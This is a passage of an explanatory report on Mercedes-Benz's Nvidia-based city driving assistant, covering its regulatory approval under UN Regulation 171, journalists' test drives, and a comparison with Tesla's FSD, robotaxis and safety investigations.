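Some of the regulation's requirements are stricter than others. It uses "shall" for things the system must always do, "shall aim to" for things it may not manage in every situation, and "shall be designed to" where inspectors can judge the design more easily than the results. When the system starts a manoeuvre itself, it "shall be designed to" follow national traffic rules. According to the regulation, full compliance may be impossible because the rules are complex and vary between countries, and the driver is expected to make up for this. An approved car may therefore still turn where a sign forbids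 it.

The original regulation took effect in September 2024, but a set of amendments known as the 02 series is more important for city driving. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that the amendments let the car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without asking the driver to confirm each one. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways, but must keep them on the wheel in cities.

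ETSC, a European road safety organisation, opposes the change. It argues that people become less attentive as a system improves, and then have only a split second to react when it fails. This is a serious objection to a system like MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, because a driver who has not touched the controls for a week may be slower to notice that the car has missed a pedestrian than one who has to correct it every five minutes.

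During the January meeting of the UN working party, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that Norway raised a similar question and worried that the amendments would bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. The chair of the task force replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems, but this didn't answer whether the earlier versions had been shown to be safe enough.

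The working party adopted the amendments anyway, and the responsible UN committee did the same in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

### The German approval

On 20 November 2026, Mercedes-Benz announced that the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's vehicle authority, had approved MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO under UN Regulation 171. *Mercedes darf assistiert durch deutsche Städte fahren* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the approval followed extensive tests. The driver still has to supervise the car (La Rocco, *KBA-Zulassung*).

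Mercedes-Benz says it is the first manufacturer to receive German approval for address-to-address assistance. BMW already had an approval under the same regulation, but that one covered a hands-free motorway assistant for the iX3, which BMW Group announced in *Smart, safe, symbiotic*.

Mercedes-Benz expects the "harmonised framework" to take effect in January 2027, according to *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026). The framework is probably the 02 series of amendments, because the regulation itself has applied since 2024. The amended rules could make it easier to introduce the system in other countries that use the regulation. It is not clear on what legal basis customers in Stuttgart and Munich can use the system in December, before the framework takes effect.

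The company plans to extend the system gradually to its other cars and vans. It may need further approvals because the regulation applies to vehicle types and treats vehicles as different types if their features significantly affect how the system performs. A tall van's sensors view the road from a different height than a CLA's, and the van takes longer to stop, so good results in one do not guarantee good results in the other.

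### Rides with company drivers

In early 2026, journalists mostly sat in the passenger seat while a Mercedes-Benz employee supervised the car. The Edmunds reviewer rode for about 50 minutes on a route through San Francisco that the company had planned. The driver intervened once, braking when a vehicle cut in close ahead of the CLA.

The car handled several harder situations without help. It obeyed signs prohibiting right turns on red. When it reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car, it waited until the other driver was clearly letting it go first. It also crossed into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked car, as there was enough time before an approaching vehicle reached it. Traffic was fairly light that morning.

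The car handled the four-way stop well for a system that does not reason in words. As in Nvidia's example of the dead traffic light, the drivers had to agree on who went first. But one polite driver at one junction is an easy case, and the ride does not show what the car would do if four drivers all hesitated.

A reporter from Mobility Engineering Technology, who had expected the system to fail within minutes, found that the car made most of the choices a human driver would. When a pedestrian mid-block seemed about to step into the road, the car moved over slightly.

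Edmunds concluded that the system was ready for release. Mercedes-Benz evidently disagreed, since it waited another year. The company had far more test drives to draw on than any reviewer, and may have known of problems that don't show up in a 50-minute drive.

La Rocco tried the system in San Jose in the spring and in Berlin in October. In San Jose it drove cautiously, waiting longer than necessary, leaving gaps in traffic unused and keeping strictly to the speed limits. Berlin has many more cyclists and pedestrians, but nobody had to take over there either. The car handled manoeuvring lorries, cargo bikes, zebra crossings and the yellow lane markings of a construction site.

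In one right turn in Berlin, the car pushed ahead a little too boldly and a cyclist had to swerve around it. The driver never intervened during the ride, so it was perfect by the usual measure. Counting interventions leaves out conflicts that other road users prevent, as the cyclist did here.

### Journalists at the wheel

In November, Mercedes-Benz let journalists supervise the system themselves in San Francisco. Not all of them drove the CLA. AUTO BILD's *Mercedes MB.Drive im Test* describes the city system in a GLC and the hands-free motorway system in a GLS.

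Bierenkoven drove a 45-minute loop through the city centre for the car site Motor1, with a company engineer in the passenger seat. At a four-way stop with a construction zone, Bierenkoven had to take over and steer the car through. The system handled a double-parked truck with oncoming traffic and a person on a rented scooter who darted in front of the car at a junction.

The construction zone is the most informative event of that drive. At an all-way stop with roadworks, the driver has to work out both where the lane now goes and whose turn it is. The system failed to handle this typical long-tail situation on its own. The report doesn't show whether the car would have stopped safely or driven somewhere it shouldn't, which is the more important difference for safety.

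Hogan's drive was shorter, a 25-minute loop from the Financial District towards the waterfront. Hogan discloses that Mercedes-Benz paid for the flight, hotel and meals. The car seemed to drive confidently and had no obvious trouble detecting other road users. Its strangest move came at a junction with two left-turn lanes. The car was already in the far left lane, but just before the turn it began to move into the other one, apparently to prepare for another turn a few blocks later. It signalled and the manoeuvre seemed legal, but it was unsettling.

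Bierenkoven thought the system felt natural, but said several other journalists found it too aggressive at junctions. They complained that it crept towards traffic lights and accelerated harder than they wanted. Engineers said some of this was deliberate, so that drivers wouldn't feel the car was stuck. The company is working on several modes that vary in how assertively the car drives.

These complaints are nearly the opposite of what La Rocco noticed in San Jose. The developers may have made the car drive more assertively between spring and autumn, though the impressions come from different people in different cities. Both faults are hard to avoid at once, because a car that doesn't hold up traffic by waiting for perfectly safe gaps will sometimes crowd a cyclist.

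Cooperative steering worked well for Bierenkoven. On a street with parked cars on both sides, the car drove close to the centre line. A nudge of the wheel moved it over, and it stayed there.

The car enforced the requirement to hold the wheel leniently. Hogan could often drive for about five minutes without a reminder when traffic was manageable and the camera detected that he was paying attention. A light touch was enough to satisfy the system. The car therefore relies heavily on eye tracking, which ETSC considers an inadequate safeguard.

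### What the drives can show

Short drives show that the car can follow a route through a busy city, pass a double-parked vehicle and accept corrections from the driver. They can also reveal weaknesses, because one clear mistake is enough to show that the car can make it.

They are much less useful for estimating how often mistakes happen. The drivers in the Edmunds and Motor1 tests each took over once, in a total of 95 minutes. Even if both drives were typical and used the same software, two interventions are too few to give a precise rate. The true average could plausibly be anything from one intervention every 13 minutes to one every six and a half hours. A commuter would find it exhausting to intervene every 13 minutes, but might stop paying attention if interventions were hours apart.

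The drives probably weren't typical, either. Mercedes-Benz chose the city, the time and at least some of the routes. Several of the tests were in San Francisco, where its engineers have had many chances to find and fix local problems. A buyer in another city will drive through junctions that nobody checked in advance.

Short drives provide almost no information about how often the system crashes. Suppose that careful human drivers crash once every 500,000 km. To show with 95% confidence that cars with the system crash no more often, testers would need about 1.5 million km without a crash. Each published drive covers a few dozen kilometres at most. Even a test that long would measure the driver and the system together, because the driver prevents some of the crashes that the system would have caused.

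Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia must have records of interventions from their own test cars, but they do not appear to have published them.

The early-access programmes could provide the first evidence from everyday driving in the West, on routes the owners choose. They will be small at first, and Mercedes-Benz will select the participants. If the company publishes only their impressions, outsiders will learn little more than they did from the journalists. To judge the system, outsiders would need the distance driven in the city, the number of interventions and the reasons for them.

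Official crash data will be limited too. American crash reports can show a pattern of similar accidents, but you can't calculate a crash rate from them unless the distance driven is also public. ETSC points out that no central EU body monitors crashes involving assisted driving, and calls for an agency to investigate them independently.

UN Regulation 171 defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision while the system is on that deploys an airbag or injures someone who then needs medical help. Counting these would help regulators recognise a dangerous system, but only after people had been hurt. The near miss with the cyclist in Berlin would not count, although near misses are far more common than injuries and could reveal a problem earlier.

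## Does Nvidia now compete with Tesla in self-driving?

Nvidia competes with Tesla indirectly, through the carmakers that buy its driving software. If someone chooses a Mercedes-Benz CLA over a Tesla for its city driving function, Tesla loses a sale and Nvidia gains some revenue. In early December 2026, hardly anyone outside China could make that choice, because the function had not yet reached customers. Tesla already had a supervised system in wide use and a robotaxi service in several American cities.

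### Rival and supplier

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires the driver to watch the road at all times, as does MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO. Both systems can follow a route from one address to another, change lanes and react to traffic. ThePrint's *Nvidia, Tesla chase same self-driving goal via varying paths*, a Bloomberg report from January 2026, describes the companies' ways of reaching consumers as increasingly overlapping. Their long-term goals are also similar. Tesla wants to run its own robotaxi network, and Nvidia wants to supply the technology for other companies' fleets from 2027.

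The main argument against calling Nvidia and Tesla competitors is that Nvidia doesn't make cars. "We build the full stack so others can," Huang said at CES, according to Teslarati's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explains difference between Tesla FSD and Alpamayo*. Nvidia sells separate systems for training, simulation and in-car computing, and customers can use any or all of them.

Tesla is one of those customers. It designs the chips in its cars but trains FSD largely on Nvidia processors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January that Tesla would have spent about $10 billion on Nvidia training hardware by the end of 2026, according to a report on Webull. Tesla also uses its own chips for training, and the total would have been higher without them (Sri, 2026, *Elon Musk Calls Out Automakers For Doing ‘Very Little’*).

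Nvidia therefore earns money when Tesla improves FSD and when Mercedes-Benz tries to catch up. Huang said Nvidia also supplies in-car computing to Waymo, the Chinese carmaker XPeng and the self-driving company Nuro. Nvidia probably benefits most from a long contest in which many companies keep buying its processors.

### What Musk and Huang said

Musk responded to the keynote the same day, 5 January, writing on his social network X that Nvidia's reasoning model was "exactly what Tesla is doing".

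This was partly true. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in early January that FSD already used some reasoning to reroute around construction and find parking, and that more would follow within the quarter. Alpamayo 1 uses reasoning for every path, but it was not in customers' cars. Tesla may therefore have been ahead in bringing some form of reasoning to customers' cars, although outsiders can't confirm this because they can't examine Tesla's model.

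A Bloomberg Television interviewer told Huang about Musk's post on 6 January. Huang replied, "I wouldn't be surprised," and called Tesla's system "the most advanced AV stack in the world". In a question-and-answer session at CES, he praised Tesla's data collection, training and simulation, and said that he owned a Tesla and that FSD worked "incredibly well". Tesla was a large Nvidia customer, so Huang had a commercial reason to be polite. Still, he was promoting Nvidia's own system that week and did not claim it was better than FSD.

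Huang has since stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is filling in for now.

Also on 6 January, Musk explained why he wasn't worried. Tesla North's *Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him as saying it takes "several years" to get from a system that "sort of works" to one that is much safer than a human. In a post quoted by CBT News, he wrote that established carmakers would then need several more years to build the cameras and computers into their cars at scale. He expected Nvidia to put pressure on Tesla "in 5 or 6 years, but probably longer".

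### Musk's long-tail argument

Musk reasoned that Nvidia would find it "easy to get to 99%" and then "super hard" to deal with the long tail. Suppose, for example, that a car passes two junctions per kilometre in a city and handles 99% of them correctly. It then makes a mistake every 50 km. If careful human drivers crash once every 500,000 km, they pass a million junctions for each crash. If every mistake by the car caused a crash, it would have to become 10,000 times as reliable to match them.

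Progress also slows as mistakes become rarer. A test car that drives 200 km a day makes about four mistakes a day if it averages one every 50 km. If it averages one every 50,000 km, the same car takes about 250 days to produce one. Developers then need a large fleet or a very good simulator to find out what to fix.

Early in 2026, journalists rode through San Francisco in CLAs that drove well, but Mercedes-Benz moved the general launch of the city function to 2027. The delay supports Musk's claim that the last part of development takes a long time, though it does not show that it takes five or six years.

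The long tail is a problem for Tesla too. In August, a driver reported that a Tesla running the latest version of FSD, 14.3.7, failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly hit a train (Lambert 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). This is only one driver's account, but a railway crossing is a far more ordinary hazard than a dead traffic light.

Musk's point about hardware is weaker for Mercedes-Benz than for other carmakers, because every CLA already has the sensors for city driving. But he was writing about hardware "at scale", and one carmaker with a few suitable models does not put much pressure on Tesla. The pressure would be much greater if a dozen carmakers used the same software, but most of those that have announced plans with Nvidia are still developing their cars.

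### The reaction of investors

Tesla's shares fell by about 3% on 6 January. Invezz's *Tesla stock down 3% today* (2026) linked the fall to both Nvidia's announcement and a steep decline in Tesla's European deliveries, so it is not a reliable measure of how investors saw Alpamayo. Invezz also wrote that Mercedes-Benz seemed ready to introduce "Alpamayo-powered systems" within months, but this confuses the developer model with the software in the car. Investors who believed it would have overestimated how soon Nvidia's reasoning models would be on the road.

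Tesla's shares ended the week 1.6% higher, at $445.01. Pierre Ferragu, a New Street Research analyst who recommended buying them, argued that Nvidia's strategy had "validated" Tesla's approach.

### The two systems compared

This table compares FSD with the system in the CLA, because those are the products that a car buyer would choose between.

| | Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | Mercedes-Benz CLA with Nvidia's software |
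|---|---|---|
| Who makes the car and sells it to the customer | Tesla | Mercedes-Benz |
| Who develops the driving software | Tesla | Nvidia, with help from Mercedes-Benz |
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors |
| Main sources of driving data | Customers' cars | Recorded drives, test cars and simulation |
| Computer in the car | Tesla's own | Nvidia Orin |
| Are the weights of the in-car model public? | No | No |
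| US price in January 2026 | $99 a month | $3,950 with three years of service |
| City driving in December 2026 | Available across the US and in some other countries | Planned for selected customers in California, Stuttgart and Munich |

Tesla can change the cameras, the computer and the software together, and it decides when an update goes out. Nvidia needs the carmaker's agreement for such changes, which adds a check but can also delay them. But Nvidia can reach the customers of many brands without building a factory or a dealer network.

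**Sensors.** Tesla argues that cameras alone are cheaper and avoid conflicts between sensors. If the camera software puts the car ahead at 40 metres and the radar measures 30, the system has to choose which measurement to use. A car with only cameras avoids this conflict, but it has no second measurement to show when the first is wrong. Most of the industry therefore prefers several types of sensor.

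Radar could most obviously help in poor visibility. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of an older Chinese news agency report. Four crashes are too few to show that cars with radar would have done better.

Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models use only camera images. Hyperion, Nvidia's hardware for driverless cars, combines cameras with radar and lidar. Some press comparisons of Nvidia and Tesla get this wrong. Gulf News' *Vision-only FSD vs. sensor fusion*, for example, describes Alpamayo as combining all three sensors.

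Tesla's largest advantage is probably the driving data from its customers' cars. In October 2025, NHTSA counted 2.88 million Teslas with FSD in the US. If each drives for an hour a day, the fleet takes about an hour to drive 115,000 hours, the size of Nvidia's whole training collection for Alpamayo 2 Super.

The difference in data matters less for ordinary driving than its size suggests. In Nvidia's own experiment, four times as much data hardly reduced the path error. More data matters much more for rare situations. If one 20-second clip in 100,000 shows a busy junction with a dead traffic light, Nvidia's 115,000 hours of data contain about 200 such clips, while Tesla's fleet would come across about 5,000 every day. Tesla can't store everything its cars record, so it has to pick out the useful moments, but it has many more to choose from.

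Nvidia's simulations can make up for this only in situations its engineers already know about. Data from customers' cars could reveal new ones, but each carmaker may want to keep its data to itself.

Nvidia publishes Alpamayo's weights, while Tesla publishes nothing comparable. The difference matters to researchers and to carmakers that want to develop their own software, but not to someone who drives a CLA.

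The Mercedes-Benz package works out to about $110 a month over three years, close to what Tesla charged for FSD at the time. But Mercedes-Benz customers had to wait for city driving, which Tesla customers could use immediately. Either company may have changed its US price since January.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla also runs a ride-hailing service using cars with nobody at the wheel. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists eight cities in Texas and Florida as of 19 November: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami. The service also covers the San Francisco Bay Area, where a driver still supervises each car because of California's rules.

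Most of the cars are Model Ys, which Tesla also sells to ordinary buyers. In Austin and Dallas, the fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla plans to introduce in Miami on 10 December. Tesla has also put the Cybercab on sale for $29,990, with deliveries planned for December. After the first month, buyers must pay $299 a month for the driving software (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*).

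A ride can be hard to get even in a city where Tesla's Robotaxi service operates. In October, Tesla published a rocket-shaped service area for Houston. The creator of Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows the service, said the area included parts of the city centre that Tesla would not serve. The Robotaxi app also quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*.

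On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles (16 million km). Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether the total includes supervised trips or tests before the service opened. If most of the miles were driverless, they would be enough to estimate how often the cars have ordinary crashes, but not fatal ones, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death.

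Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, remains the benchmark for driverless cars, with more than 200 million autonomous miles and the most paid driverless rides in the US. In late October, it expanded its service in five areas by a total of nearly 250 square miles (650 km²) within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

### Safety investigations of Tesla

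American authorities have opened several investigations into Tesla's systems. The largest concerns FSD, the supervised system in customers' cars. In October 2025, NHTSA began to examine 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The reports included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people. In six cases, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. NHTSA also planned to look at how FSD behaves near railway crossings, ten months before the driver's report about the train.

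Two newer inquiries are about the robotaxis:

- On 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab began carrying passengers, NHTSA opened an audit of its safety certification. American safety standards assume that a car has controls such as a brake pedal. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.
- On 9 October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that accuses the robotaxis of speeding in school zones. The evidence in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) consists of a handful of reports, including three videos, and no crashes. The agency has yet to decide whether the petition justifies a full investigation.

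Fatal crashes get the most attention but are hard to interpret. In July, federal investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell (2026), *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson (2026)) identified three others from federal filings. "Engaged" means that FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot was reportedly on, not that it caused the crash. The public can't easily find out whether it did, because the federal records are heavily redacted.

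Nvidia has no comparable record for city driving because American owners have not yet used the CLA's city function. The lack of a record doesn't show that Nvidia's system is safer, and owners will probably meet some of the same problems once they start using it. A fair comparison will require crash rates per kilometre on similar roads, which neither company publishes in a form outsiders can check.

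### Robotaxis with Nvidia's technology

Nvidia's robotaxi business consists mainly of agreements, most of them centred on DRIVE Hyperion, a platform that carmakers can combine with Nvidia's driving software or their own. In June, Nvidia announced that more carmakers, software companies and ride-hailing firms would use the platform, and called it "level 4-ready" (Davison (2026), in *Nvidia Drive Hyperion aims to power a robotaxi-ready world*). The phrase describes the hardware, and a car with enough sensors and computing power for Level 4 still needs software that can drive without supervision and permission to use it.

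Nvidia presented its European projects at a conference in Berlin in October. Potter reports that none was yet running as a full commercial service on public roads, and that most still needed regulatory approval.

| Company | Plan | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt, with cars from Lucid | At least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe | Data collection in Madrid to start in 2027 if regulators agree; Germany next |
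| Mercedes-Benz | Cars with Level 3 and Level 4 functions | Partnership extended |
| Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles | Driverless version of the ID. Buzz van | Vehicle presented in Berlin |
| Volvo Cars | Future cars that drive complex routes from door to door | Hyperion and Alpamayo chosen |
| Einride | Driverless freight trucks | Next version of its software in development |

Bolt's plan is the most ambitious, with 25 times as many cars as Tesla's robotaxi fleet, which NHTSA estimates at about 1,000. But Tesla's cars are carrying passengers, and Bolt has not begun to collect the data it needs to adapt Nvidia's software to European roads.

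Mercedes-Benz also plans to offer driverless S-Class limousines with Nvidia's technology through Uber. Its October agreement with Nvidia aims for "safe highly automated driving in the next decade", according to Zurvas. That timetable is much more cautious than Huang's, who said in January that he hoped to see robotaxi fleets with Nvidia's technology as early as 2027.

Nvidia could have an advantage with European regulators, who want evidence before a system goes on the road. In Berlin, Nvidia introduced Halos Safe, which combines results from simulation, laboratory tests and road trials so that a regulator can trace each safety claim to particular tests. Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and JLR belong to the group behind it. Its effect on the speed of approvals will become clear only when one of these companies applies for approval.

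### Carmakers have other suppliers

Nvidia competes most directly with other companies that sell driving software to carmakers. Mercedes-Benz calls Nvidia its "most important strategic partner in automated driving", but uses Momenta's software in China and has chosen Wayve for another model.

Using three software suppliers is sensible for a carmaker. If Nvidia's software is late, Mercedes-Benz can give more models to Wayve, and having an alternative helps it negotiate the price. But it also limits how far Nvidia can repeat Tesla's approach. Every Tesla sends back data in the same format from the same cameras, whereas each of Mercedes-Benz's suppliers will get only part of the driving data from its cars.

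Hyperion is open to other companies' software, so a carmaker could drop Nvidia's driving software and still buy Nvidia's computer. Tesla makes its own computer, so it is one of the few companies Nvidia can't expect to sell one to.

### How much Nvidia earns from cars

Cars are a very small part of Nvidia's business. In the quarter to 25 January 2026, its automotive revenue was $604 million, 6% more than a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q4 shines, sees strong hyperscaler, enterprise demand*. Nvidia (2026) reported total revenue of $68.1 billion, so cars contributed 0.9%. That share was down from about 1.4% a year earlier because total revenue grew by 73%.

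That was the last quarter for which Nvidia published a separate automotive figure. Nvidia now reports cars in a segment called Edge Computing, together with gaming, workstations and robots, according to its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Our World in Data (2026) compared the old and new figures and found that the new segment is the sum of the older, smaller ones.

Nvidia's Edge Computing segment, which includes automotive, brought in $8.2 billion of the company's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to 25 October, according to Gasgoo's *NVIDIA's Q3 Revenue Hits $115.8 Billion, Nearly Doubling Year Over Year* (2026). That is about 7% of the total, and automotive's share was probably far smaller. Cars made up about a tenth of the segment in January. If that proportion stayed the same, they brought in roughly $850 million in the October quarter, or 0.7% of Nvidia's revenue.

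These figures leave out much of what Nvidia earns from self-driving, because the company presumably counts training processors as data-centre sales. At the January rate, Nvidia's automotive segment would take more than four years to earn as much as Musk expected Tesla alone to have spent on training hardware by the end of 2026.
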